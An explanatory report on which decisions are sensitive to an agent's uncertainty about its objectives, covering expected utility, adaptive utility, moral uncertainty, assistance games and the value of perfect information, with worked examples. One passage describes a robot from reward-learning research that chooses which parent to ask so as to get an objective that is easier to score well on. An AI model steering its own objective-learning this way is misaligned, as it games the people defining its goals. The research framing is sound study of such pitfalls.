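# Which decisions are sensitive to an agent's uncertainty about its own objectives

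## What does it mean for an agent to be uncertain about its own objectives?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between options when it does not know everything relevant to the choice. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a company or a robot. The standard theory allows the agent to be unsure about almost any fact, from tomorrow's weather to the effects of a drug, but assumes that it knows what it is trying to achieve. Many agents are unsure of their objectives too. Someone can take a job without knowing whether she cares more about the salary or the free evenings. A doctor can know what every treatment does and still be unsure what she morally ought to do. Engineers build machines to serve users whose wishes the machines can only estimate.

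Uncertainty about its own objectives often does an agent no harm. In many decisions, the agent does best by averaging the objectives it thinks possible, weighted by their probability, and acting as though it were certain of the average. The decisions worth studying are those where this method gives the wrong answer.

### Utility, credence and expected utility

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, and the agent has more reason to bring about outcomes with higher numbers. A *credence* is the probability the agent gives to something. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) sets out a standard way to define both using bets. An agent's credence in an event is the price it would think fair for a ticket that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. For utility, the best outcome is assigned 1 and the worst 0. The utility of any outcome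 in between is the probability p at which the agent would be indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

With both in hand, the *expected utility* of an action A is the sum, over its possible outcomes O, of each outcome's utility times its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

The standard advice is to choose the action for which this sum is highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will bring partial relief. One of B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. If the cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then B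 and C each score 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A scores 90. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two would do better.

Jill knows she wants a healthy patient but is unsure about a fact. In one of Houlding's examples, by contrast, a patient is unsure what she wants. She must choose between treatments that differ in how fast they work and how bad the side effects are. She has never been in this position before, and she doesn't know whether she cares only about speed or equally about keeping side effects mild. Learning more about how the treatments work can't settle that for her. She is uncertain about her *objective*, the utility function that captures what she is trying to achieve, and the two possibilities are her *candidate objectives*.

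One candidate objective is t and the other is 0.5t + 0.5s, where t scores the speed of recovery and s scores the mildness of the side effects. Her *average objective* is the sum of the candidates, each multiplied by her credence in it. With a credence of one half in each, this is 0.75t + 0.25s.

That sum assumes that a point on one candidate's scale is worth a point on the other's. Nothing so far guarantees this, because the betting method fixes a utility function only up to a choice of zero and unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Houlding shows that the choice of scale can change the agent's decision. Suppose one candidate objective scores option X at 2 and option Y at 4, while the other scores X at 1 and Y at 0, and the agent gives each candidate a credence of one half. The averages are 1.5 for X and 2 for Y, so the agent chooses Y. Multiplying the second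 candidate's scores by three leaves its ranking of every option and every gamble unchanged, but the averages become 2.5 for X and 2 for Y, so the agent chooses X.

To put two possible sets of tastes on a common scale, Houlding has the agent compare gambles whose prizes include being a person with one set or the other. Nobody can actually play such a gamble, because nobody chooses her own true tastes. The exercise is strained but imaginable for one person weighing two sets of tastes she might have, and much more contentious for rival moral theories. A common scale is therefore an assumption, and the average objective makes no sense without it.

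### Three kinds of uncertain agent

The patient is unsure of her tastes, a case that the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot took up in the 1970s. In *Adaptive Utility* (1987), they point out that the usual theory lets a decision maker revise her probabilities when she gets new information but makes no provision for revising her utilities. Under *adaptive utility*, she holds credences about what her true tastes are and updates them from experience by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Houlding illustrates this with a shopper who has to buy either an apple or a banana for lunch and has eaten many apples but never a banana.

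Houlding separates the shopper's *state of mind*, which is what she truly prefers, from the *state of nature*, which determines what she ends up with. Her state of mind doesn't affect what she gets, only what it is worth to her. The two states can still be correlated. If a baker is good at guessing what the day's customers will like, a carrot cake in the window is some evidence to a passer-by that she likes carrot cake.

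Real cases usually mix uncertainty about objectives with uncertainty about facts. Houlding asks why anyone would test-drive a car if she already knew how much she liked it. A test drive does teach the driver about her own preferences, but it also shows her facts about the car, such as how it corners.

One might also doubt that an agent can be unsure of its own preferences. On a view long common in economics, a preference is just a pattern in what someone chooses. A shopper who has never faced a choice would then have no preference about it and could only predict what she would choose. Adaptive utility requires something like the view in *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023), which takes preferences to be mental states that cause choices and so leaves more room for people to be wrong about their own.

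*Moral uncertainty* is a different condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles rather than about the facts that matter morally. A planner might be convinced that people's welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does too. Knowing exactly how a new road will look and whom it will serve may not settle the question. She also can't settle it by experience, as the shopper can by tasting, so only argument and reflection might help her decide.

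Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty should affect what one does. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden have each defended a version of the view that what you ought to do depends on the true moral principles and your beliefs about ordinary facts, not on your beliefs about the principles. Harman argues that otherwise moral ignorance would excuse wrongdoing, and she thinks it doesn't. The usual reply is that we don't know the true principles, so we have to decide using our uncertain beliefs. That reply seems strong enough to make the question worth asking, because even if Harman is right about blame, the planner still has to approve the road or turn it down.

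The remaining kind of agent is a machine built to serve someone whose preferences it doesn't know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter only the human can see. Researchers now mostly call such models *assistance games*. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates the three principles behind them, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out unsure what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

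This robot has one fixed aim, to do well by the human, so in one respect it is sure of its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that a robot which learns its owner wants coffee in the morning should not start wanting coffee itself. The robot is uncertain about a fact about someone else's mind, which makes it more like Jill than the planner. The mathematics is the same for all of them, however, because each spreads credence over several utility functions and has to act before knowing which is right.

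There may be no correct objective for an agent to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises this objection to assistance games, in which a robot tries to estimate a person's true utility function. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's claim that some human values have no common measure. If Berlin was right, that function does not exist, and being unsure whether a person has a utility function is different from being unsure which one she has. The same problem arises when a person tries to estimate her own.

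Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of uncertainty*, use the term *ethical uncertainty* for an agent's inability to assign precise utilities to consequences. They conclude that one cannot recast it as uncertainty about facts without making it more severe. So treating an agent's own objective as one more unknown fact is a modelling choice. It works when the agent can give each candidate objective a credence and put them all on one scale, which many real agents can do only roughly.

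### Unsure now, or different later

All three agents learn about an objective that stays fixed. A person's objectives can also change. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a child who wants to be a firefighter and grows up to prefer tax accountancy. Some changes like this are only the result of learning. Perhaps the child always wanted a quiet, secure life and later learned that firefighting wouldn't provide one. Other changes are fundamental, meaning that what the person wants has shifted and no new information explains it.

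The distinction between learning about one's preferences and having them change is clear in theory but hard to apply. Cyert and DeGroot thought adaptive utility could help explain fads, with shoppers dropping a product as they revised their beliefs about how much they liked it. Houlding thinks fads more likely reflect real changes in taste. It would be difficult to tell who is right from sales records alone.

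The difference between learning and a change in tastes still affects what an agent should do. A shopper who has learned something since last week can make a better decision now, so her earlier self had good reason to leave it to her. If only her tastes have changed, she wants something else but knows no more than before, and whether her earlier self should have made room for that is a separate question. Houlding describes a proposal by the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen for handling changing tastes, in which the agent chooses as if its present preferences were permanent, then reconsiders at each later choice. The agent doesn't have to predict its own tastes, but it risks making early commitments that are hard to undo.

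Reflection can also alter a person's values in a way that fits neither description well. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025), someone who thinks harder about her options may come to specify her existing commitments more precisely. Unlike Cyert and DeGroot's shopper, she hasn't discovered a number that was there from the start, but she hasn't become a different person either.

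### Disagreement and sensitivity

When people say that a decision "depends on what you want", they can mean two things.

An agent's uncertainty about its objectives may mean that different actions are best under different candidate objectives. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing which of more than 10^400 possible houses the player has in mind. The assistant needs to know very little about the goal to dig out the foundation, since nearly any house needs one. It needs specific knowledge to add the final decorations, because the right ones depend on which house the player wants.

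Calling a decision sensitive to uncertainty may also mean that the uncertainty itself changes the best choice. A *sensitive decision* in this sense is one where the best choice for the uncertain agent differs from the best choice for an agent certain that its objective is the average of the candidates. Disagreement between the candidate objectives does not by itself make a decision sensitive. The rest of this report is about sensitive decisions.

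In an example from the 2016 assistance-game paper, a robot makes office supplies for someone who may prefer paperclips or staples. It can make 90 of either item, or 50 of each. Suppose it gives a credence of one half to "only paperclips matter" and one half to "only staples matter". Under the first objective the best choice is 90 paperclips, and under the second it is 90 staples. But each item is worth half a point on average, so 90 of one kind scores 45 and the mixed batch scores 50. The robot should therefore make the mixed batch, though it isn't the best choice under either objective. A second robot, certain that its user values the two items equally at half a point each, would do the same sums and make the same batch, so the first robot's uncertainty makes no difference to its decision.

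Suppose an apple is worth 6 to the shopper, and a banana is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, for an average of 5. If she is buying one lunch, she should take the apple, and so should someone who is certain that a banana is worth 5 to her. If she is buying ten lunches, the person who is certain should still take ten apples, for a total of 60. The unsure shopper should start with a banana. She expects 5 from it, and after eating it she knows which fruit she prefers. Eating that fruit for the other nine lunches is worth 8 a day on average, so her expected total is 77. The candidate objectives disagree just as much over one lunch as over ten, but only the ten-lunch decision is sensitive to her uncertainty, because she can use what she learns from the first lunch to choose the rest.

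The candidate objectives must still disagree about something for uncertainty to affect a decision. If a single plan is best under every candidate objective, it is also best on average, so uncertainty makes no difference. But candidate objectives can agree about the next move and differ about later ones. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot helping a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. Once the person has put down the first block, the robot can add the next one on top or at the side, and either move is right for both shapes. The shapes call for different blocks only later. If the robot could also pause to ask which shape the person wants, a robot that already knew would never ask, whichever shape it was, but an unsure robot might have reason to. So agreement about the next move alone doesn't show that the next move is insensitive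 to uncertainty.

Unlike the single lunch, the ten lunches offer a chance to learn. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) restates the known result that if an agent cannot learn more about its reward, it can replace its spread of possible reward functions with their average and behave exactly as before.

### The valley

We use one example throughout. A landowner could build on her wild valley. She is unsure whether she cares more about the income or about the valley staying wild, and she gives a credence of 0.6 to income and 0.4 to the valley. In each of two periods, building yields 5 if she cares more about income and −5 if she cares more about the valley, while leaving it wild yields 0 either way. The numbers are on a common scale, so 5 points of one objective count as much as 5 points of the other.

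| Each period | If income matters (0.6) | If the valley matters (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 5 | −5 | 1 |
| Leave it wild | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 1 per period, compared with 0 for leaving the valley wild. Her candidate objectives disagree about whether to build, but whether her decision is sensitive to her uncertainty depends on facts not in the table, such as whether she can pull the buildings down and whether she will learn anything more about her objectives before the second period.

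## When can the agent ignore that uncertainty and act on its average objective?

Suppose the landowner will never learn more about whether she values income or the valley more. If she builds in both periods, her total is 10 if income matters more and −10 if the valley does, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2. Building in only one period has an expected value of 1, and leaving the valley wild is worth 0. She should build in both periods, as she would if she were certain that building was worth 1 per period. Whether she can pull the buildings down later makes no difference, because she will never have a reason to.

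Leaving the valley wild is also a bet on one of her objectives. It has a 60% chance of missing out on 10 points, which is higher than the 40% chance that building loses her 10 points.

### A single choice

The landowner's two methods of scoring a plan agree because expected utility is linear in the utility function. Doubling every utility doubles the expected utility, and the expected utility of a sum of two utility functions is the sum of their expected utilities.

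Let the candidate objectives be U₁, U₂ and so on, with credences c₁, c₂ and so on. To score an action A, the agent can work out its expected utility under each candidate and then average the results:

Value of A = Σᵢ cᵢ × [Σ P(O | A) × Uᵢ(O)]

The inner sum runs over outcomes O and the outer one over objectives. Since this is only multiplication and addition, the agent can do the two sums in the other order:

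Value of A = Σ P(O | A) × [Σᵢ cᵢ × Uᵢ(O)]

The expression in brackets is the average objective's score for outcome O, so the whole line is the expected utility of A for an agent certain of the average objective. Both agents give every action the same score, so they make the same choice.

For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the council refuses the landowner permission to build this period, in which case the valley stays wild. Applying is then worth 2.5 if income matters and −2.5 if the valley does, for an average of 0.6 × 2.5 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.5. If she averages the objectives first, building is worth 1 and leaving the valley wild is worth 0, so a 50% chance of each is again worth 0.5.

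Houlding reaches the same conclusion from the standard axioms of rational choice. He shows that an agent who accepts them and has definite credences about her own tastes must rank her options by their average utility. The average is then her working utility function, even if it matches none of the tastes she might truly have. He concludes that allowing for uncertain tastes makes no difference to a one-off decision.

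### A plan with many steps

The result also holds for long plans. The usual model for these is a *Markov decision process*, which has five parts: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The reward function R gives each state a number, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total discounted reward it can expect:

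V(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

Here s₀ is the starting state, s₁ the next state, and so on. Instead of adding up the rewards step by step, one can add them up state by state. Let d(s) be the expected number of visits to state s under the policy, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ of a visit. Then

V(π) = Σ d(s) × R(s)

Researchers rescale these visit counts to add up to one and call the result the policy's *occupancy measure*. It is a standard tool, used for example in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025). The counts depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on the rewards. A fixed policy therefore has the same counts under every candidate objective, so the agent can average the rewards first, just as it averaged the utilities in a single choice.

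A cleaning robot alternates between the kitchen and the hall, starting in the kitchen, with discount factor γ = 0.5. Its discounted visits to the kitchen are 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, and its discounted visits to the hall are 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. If one candidate objective gives a reward of 3 for the kitchen and 6 for the hall, the policy is worth 4/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 6 = 8. If another gives 0 and 3, the policy is worth 2. With equal credence in each objective, the policy's average value is 5. Averaging the rewards first gives 1.5 for the kitchen and 4.5 for the hall, and the policy's value is again 4/3 × 1.5 + 2/3 × 4.5 = 5.

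*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proves that acting on the mean reward is optimal for a machine that learns by watching an expert. The machine tries to infer the expert's reward function, but usually several would explain the same behaviour, so it assigns each a probability. A state's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, which in matrix form is V = R + γTV, where T holds the policy's transition probabilities. Solving for V gives V = (I − γT)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The entries of (I − γT)⁻¹ are the discounted visit counts, so a given policy's value is a fixed set of weights times the reward, and its expected value is its value under the mean reward. The policy that is best for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected value from every starting state.

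Their theorem as stated goes further than this, because it covers many ways of combining the machine's losses from different starting states. A loss is how far the machine's policy falls short of the best policy for the true reward. The theorem holds for the sum of the losses but can fail for the largest loss. Suppose two objectives are equally likely, and write each option as a pair of losses, the first under the first objective and the second under the second. The machine can choose between (0, 10) and (11, 0) from one starting state, and between (10, 0) and (0, 11) from the other. Averaging picks (0, 10) and (10, 0), so the largest loss is 10 whichever objective is true. Picking (0, 10) and (0, 11) instead makes the largest loss either 0 or 11, which averages only 5.5. Averaging is therefore right for an agent that cares about its expected total, but not for every other measure of success.

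When the theorem applies, the machine can plan for one reward function instead of testing each policy against all of them, which saves a great deal of work. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to predict how much reward a person attaches to a state, given examples of that person's behaviour. The training minimises squared error, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average reward given the behaviour. A robot can then plan with that one prediction. The method came close to the best possible score on an existing benchmark where the people demonstrating a task make mistakes.

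### The average and the likeliest objective

Acting on the average objective is different from acting on the most likely one. Suppose a traveller is booking a holiday and thinks she is equally likely to want to hike or to swim.

| Holiday | If she wants to hike | If she wants to swim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Coast | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Lake | 6 | 6 | 6 |

She should book the lake, even though neither objective ranks it first. If she gave hiking a credence of 0.55 and acted only on the more likely objective, she would book the mountains, which average 5.5, instead of the lake, which still averages 6.

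Ramachandran and Amir warn against relying on the likeliest reward function for a similar reason. In their problem the credences often have several peaks, and the highest one can be unrepresentative of the rest. They tested their averaging method on randomly generated decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using imperfect experts. It recovered the rewards more accurately, and found better policies, than an earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. They show that the earlier algorithm amounts to picking the likeliest reward function when the expert is flawless and its whole policy is known. But the two methods used different prior credences, so averaging may not account for all of the improvement.

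The traveller's credences still matter. If her credence that she wants to hike rises to 0.7, the mountains average 7 and she should book them instead. But how widely the candidate objectives' values spread around a given average makes no difference. Suppose the mountains were worth 20 if she wants to hike and −10 if she wants to swim, and the coast the reverse. With equal credences the averages are still 5, 5 and 6, so she should still book the lake, as should an agent who was certain that the three holidays were worth 5, 5 and 6.

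### What the result assumes

An agent can safely replace its candidate objectives with their average if:

1. it will learn nothing more about its objective;
2. or, if it will learn something, nothing it does now affects what it learns or its power to use it;
3. the candidate objectives share a common scale;
4. the agent ranks its options by their average value;
5. its objective is independent of the facts it is unsure about, or it averages over both together.

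**Learning.** The proof compares fixed plans, which can respond to facts, such as whether the council grants permission, but not to new information about the objective. If the cleaning robot could see its reward after each visit, it would soon work out which objective was true and could change its route. Its visit counts would then depend on the objective, so it could no longer average the objectives before choosing a plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an off switch has this effect too, because a person who reaches for it shows the robot something about what she wants.

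Even an agent that expects to learn its objective can sometimes ignore its uncertainty until then. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study an assistant that will learn the true reward function at a random time it can't influence. They prove that the value of its policy is the average reward it collects before it finds out, plus its ability to pursue the true objective afterwards. They measure that ability by averaging the best results it could achieve under each candidate reward function. If the assistant never finds out, only the average reward matters. If every state would leave it equally able to pursue the true objective, its behaviour can't affect the second part, so it should maximise the average reward until it finds out.

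The valley example shows why. Suppose the landowner will learn her true objective before the second period whatever she does, and that she can put up or clear buildings at no cost. In the second period she will build only if income matters, which is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 on average. She can expect that 3 whether or not she builds now. So in the first period she is choosing only between 1 for building and 0 for leaving the valley wild, and she should build, just as she would if she expected to learn nothing.

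Houlding used this kind of reasoning against Cyert and DeGroot, who had claimed that an agent expecting news about its tastes should choose differently today even when its choice has no effect on the news. He thought they were mistaken because an agent must expect its beliefs after the news to match, on average, its beliefs now. The landowner has a 0.6 chance of coming to value building at 5 and a 0.4 chance of coming to value it at −5, which averages to 1, the value she gives it now. His conclusion holds when today's choice also doesn't change her later options. If she could never remove the buildings, building now would take away her chance to act on the news, and Cyert and DeGroot could be right.

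**Influence over what the agent learns.** The shopper with ten lunches to buy has this influence, because she learns about bananas only by eating one. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes a robot that can collect money, worth 10 if it ought to be a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if it ought to be a doctor. It can ask its mother or its father which career is right, and the first answer settles the matter. If it expects its mother to say "banker" and its father to say "doctor", it does better by asking its mother, even though she is further away and each move takes 0.1 off its score. The robot is choosing the objective that is easier to score well on, rather than finding out which one was right all along, and the averaging result does not allow for that choice.

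**A common scale.** Rescaling one candidate objective can change the choice, as Houlding's example with options X and Y showed.

Some agents don't rank options by their average reward. A landowner who judged each plan by its worst case would leave the valley wild, because she could lose 5 a period by building. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes shrinking each estimated reward according to its uncertainty, so an uncertain option averaging 7 could rank below a certain 6. An example in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that an agent that guards against the worst case may do best by choosing at random. Randomising never helps an agent that averages, because a mixture of two options can't score higher than the better of them.

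**Independence from the facts.** In the proof, each outcome had the same probability under every candidate objective. Houlding describes a kiosk where this isn't true. It sells either ice cream or hot dogs, depending on the weather the manager expects, and a passer-by's preference between the two also depends on the weather.

Suppose hot and cold days are equally likely and the manager always forecasts correctly. Ice cream is worth 10 to the passer-by on a hot day and nothing on a cold one, and hot dogs are the reverse. She must decide whether to walk to the kiosk before she knows the weather. If she averages her objectives first, ice cream and hot dogs are each worth 5, so she would choose a sandwich worth 7 instead. But the kiosk always has what she wants, so walking there is worth 10.

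Her mistake is to average over her tastes and over the stock separately, although the two are correlated. She should score each combination of taste and outcome, then weight each score by the probability of that combination. Including the weather in the description of each outcome also works, because "ice cream on a hot day" is worth 10 and "ice cream on a cold day" never happens. Either way, she can again act as though she were certain of her objective, although she has learned nothing about the weather or her tastes.

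### Does uncertainty make an agent cautious?

In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, the LessWrong user michaelcohen (2023) argues that our intuition is slightly wrong when we expect an agent that is unsure of its objective to act cautiously until it knows more. The post is dated March 2023, but it probably dates from 2019, since Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* links to it.

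The *entropy* of an agent's credences measures how uncertain it is, and is highest when they are spread evenly over many objectives. It follows from the averaging result that, however high the entropy, an agent that expects no future observation to change its credences will act as though it were certain of the average. michaelcohen suggests that people who expect caution from an uncertain agent are thinking of *expected information gain*, meaning how far the agent expects its credences to move. The post measures this with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The landowner is equally uncertain today whether or not she will learn more, but her expected gain differs. If she will never learn more, it is zero. If she will learn the whole truth, it is 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4), or about 0.97 bits.

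Shah agreed in the comments that uncertainty about the utility function matters only while the agent can still learn more about that function. He said he spoke of uncertainty because that is what a programmer would change, by replacing one known reward function with a distribution over several. According to his review, an AI system that starts out unsure of what people want behaves like any other utility maximiser once it has learned everything it can, and people would then have to hope that it had learned the right objective.

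The two disagreed about how soon that would happen. michaelcohen cited a theorem to claim that the expected gain falls to zero "pretty fast". Shah replied that the theorem covers only the limit, not the rate. michaelcohen conceded this but believed that the gains over all time have a finite sum, which would make them shrink faster than 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far. A finite sum forces the gains towards zero but doesn't guarantee that rate, because an agent could still learn in increasingly rare bursts whose gains exceed 1/t.

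Expected information gain is a better guide than uncertainty to whether the agent should act differently, but it doesn't settle the question. When the landowner can clear away her buildings at no cost and will learn the truth anyway, her expected gain is as large as it could be, but she should still build at once. The prospect of learning can also justify taking a risk. It leads the shopper with ten lunches ahead of her to start with the banana, which she might not like at all.

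## How much would knowing the true objective improve a given decision?

An agent with a high expected information gain may still never choose differently, or may choose differently and be hardly any better off. Decision analysts have measures of how information affects the choice itself. They developed these measures mostly for uncertain facts, such as how often a drug works, but they also apply to uncertain objectives.

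### Four measures

Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, describe three measures that medical analysts commonly use and argue for a fourth. All four are easy to calculate in the case of the landowner, who is unsure whether building is worth 5 or −5 a period to her.

Analysts traditionally find the threshold at which the best choice changes and check how close the current estimate is to it. The landowner's estimate is 1 and her choice changes at 0, so on a scale from −5 to 5 her estimate is close. Analysts also draw the range of payoffs as horizontal bars in a *tornado diagram*. If the landowner builds in both periods, her bar runs from −10 to 10. Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues (2018), in *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, point out that these diagrams require only a range of values for each unknown. That makes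 them easy to produce, but they show the worst case rather than the likely one.

The probability that learning the true objective would change the choice is more informative. For the landowner this is 0.4, because she would leave the valley wild only if she learned that the valley matters more to her.

Felli and Hazen prefer the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI), which is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns the truth before choosing. If the agent has credence cᵢ in candidate objective i, and EUᵢ(A) is the expected utility of action A when that objective is true, then

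EVPI = Σᵢ cᵢ × [max_A EUᵢ(A)] − max_A [Σᵢ cᵢ × EUᵢ(A)]

The term before the minus sign is the value the agent expects if it learns its objective before choosing an action, and the term after it is the value it expects from the one action that is best on average. If the landowner could learn her objective before the first period, she would build in both periods if income matters and never build if the valley matters, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Without learning anything, she builds in both periods and expects 2, so her EVPI is 6 − 2 = 4.

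One can reach the same number another way. Call the action that is best on average A*. The part after the minus sign is the average of EUᵢ(A*), so

EVPI = Σᵢ cᵢ × [max_A EUᵢ(A) − EUᵢ(A*)]

The bracketed term is what the agent loses by choosing A* when objective i is true, and it is zero when A* is the best choice under i. EVPI is therefore the probability that learning the true objective would change the choice, times the average loss avoided when it does. For the landowner, that is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

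In *The value of perfect information for the problem*, Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano (2024) calculate the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) for a textbook case. A company owns land with a one-in-four chance of holding oil. It can sell the land for $90,000, or drill and either make $700,000 or lose $100,000. Drilling makes $100,000 on average, so the company should drill. Knowing whether there was oil would change that decision only if the land were dry, when selling would leave the company $190,000 better off. The EVPI is therefore 0.75 × $190,000 = $142,500.

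They doubt that a sensible manager would pay $142,500 for a survey, since drilling costs less and would also reveal whether there is oil. They propose a lower limit, here $90,000, so that the sale price always covers the survey. But $142,500 is the right limit for a manager who ranks options by their average value. After paying it, he ends up with $557,500 if there is oil and loses $52,500 if there isn't, which averages to the same $100,000 he could expect from drilling without a survey. The lower limit suits someone who refuses to risk a loss and so isn't ranking options by their average value.

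When the uncertainty is about an objective, EVPI also depends on the common scale used to compare the possible objectives. If the landowner counted each point of the valley objective three times as much, building in both periods would average 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. She would then leave the valley wild, and knowing her true objective would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 instead of 4.

With the scale fixed, an agent can lose at most its EVPI by ignoring its uncertainty, because learning along the way can't beat knowing the truth from the start. The shopper with ten lunches to buy would expect 80 points if she already knew whether she liked bananas and 60 if she acted on her average tastes, so her EVPI is 20. If she tries a banana first, she expects 77, gaining 17 of those 20 points.

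### How likely a change is, and how much it matters

Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, argue that measures based only on the chance of a different choice can greatly overstate sensitivity, because the resulting change in payoff is often small. They support this by reworking three published medical problems.

*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which the two measures give different results. An engineer must choose one of three protective systems, which cost 13, 15 and 17 million euros. The more expensive systems are stronger, so the expected damage falls from 5.31 to 0.84 to 0.12 million euros. The 15-million system has the lowest expected total cost, at 15.84 million.

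| Unknown | Chance that knowing it changes the choice | Value of knowing it (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| How heavy the peak loads tend to be | 0.37 | 336,000 |
| Strength of the 13-million system | 0.36 | 459,000 |
| Strength of the 15-million system | 0.07 | 81,000 |
| Strength of the 17-million system | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of a failure | 0.01 | 2,000 |

Learning about the loads is slightly more likely to change the choice than learning about the cheapest system's strength, but it is worth about a quarter less. The most expensive system's strength is as uncertain as the others', but learning about it has no value. That system's price alone exceeds the 15.84 million the engineer already expects to pay, so the engineer wouldn't choose it even if it never failed.

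In 1999, Felli and Hazen reworked a 1987 analysis of treatments for pyriform sinus cancer, which affects the lower throat. The options included surgery, radiation and combinations of the two. The original analysts scored each option in quality-adjusted weeks of survival, counting a week for less if the treatment left the patient worse off. At their best estimates, a week after surgery was worth 0.7 of a healthy week, and a week after radiation 0.9. These two weights express what the patient values, so they are part of her objective. Most of the other parameters, such as the chance of dying in surgery, are facts.

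Surgery followed by radiation came out best, with 108 quality-adjusted weeks. Having looked for thresholds where the choice would flip, the original analysts called it sensitive to five parameters:

- the chance of dying in surgery
- the chance of disease-free survival after surgery
- the extra benefit of combining surgery with radiation
- the quality-of-life weight for surgery
- the quality-of-life weight for radiation

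Felli and Hazen gave the uncertain parameters probability distributions, based on the ranges in the original paper, and estimated EVPI by simulation. Knowing all of them would be worth 6.066 weeks, or 5.62% of the 108 weeks. Knowing any one of the five flagged parameters would be worth less than 1.2%, or about nine days. The most valuable single parameter to know was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, which the original analysts had not flagged.

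These figures depend on distributions that Felli and Hazen had to choose themselves, and they accept that the decision maker decides how small a gain is too small to matter. A gain of a few days wouldn't justify a large clinical trial to measure surgical mortality more precisely, but it might well justify an hour's conversation in which a patient works out how much she would mind the effects of surgery. Even so, the two weights looked important when the analysts asked only whether they could change the choice, and much less important once Felli and Hazen measured how much that change would gain. They say this agrees with their wider empirical work, in which conventional methods typically overstated sensitivity.

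### Learning part of the truth

An agent can rarely learn everything at once. *Partial EVPI* is the value of learning one unknown, or a group of them, while averaging over the rest. If φ stands for what the agent learns and V(A) for the payoff of action A, then

Partial EVPI = E_φ[max_A E[V(A) | φ]] − max_A E[V(A)]

This calculation can separate uncertainty about an objective from uncertainty about facts. Suppose the landowner is also unsure about the property market, which has even odds of being good or bad and will stay the same in both periods. If income matters more to her, building yields 10 a period in a good market and nothing in a bad one. The average is still 5, so knowing her objective is still worth 4.

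If she learned only the state of the market, building would average 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 a period in a good market and −2 in a bad one. She would build only in a good market and expect 0.5 × 8 = 4 in total, which is 2 more than she expects now. Knowing both her objective and the market would raise her expected total by 4, the same as knowing her objective alone. If she knows that income matters more, she can build without checking the market, because she breaks even in a bad one.

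Two pieces of information can also be worth more together than separately. Someone is offered a job in another city and doesn't know whether she would enjoy the work or the city. Each is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 to her, and she subtracts 16 for the trouble of moving. On average she would lose 6 by moving, so she stays. If she learned only that she would enjoy the work, moving would still average 10 + 5 − 16 = −1, and the same is true of the city. If she learned about both, she would move only if she would enjoy both, which has a one in four chance and would gain her 4. Learning about both is therefore worth 1 on average, while learning about either one alone is worth nothing. An analyst who tested her tastes one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

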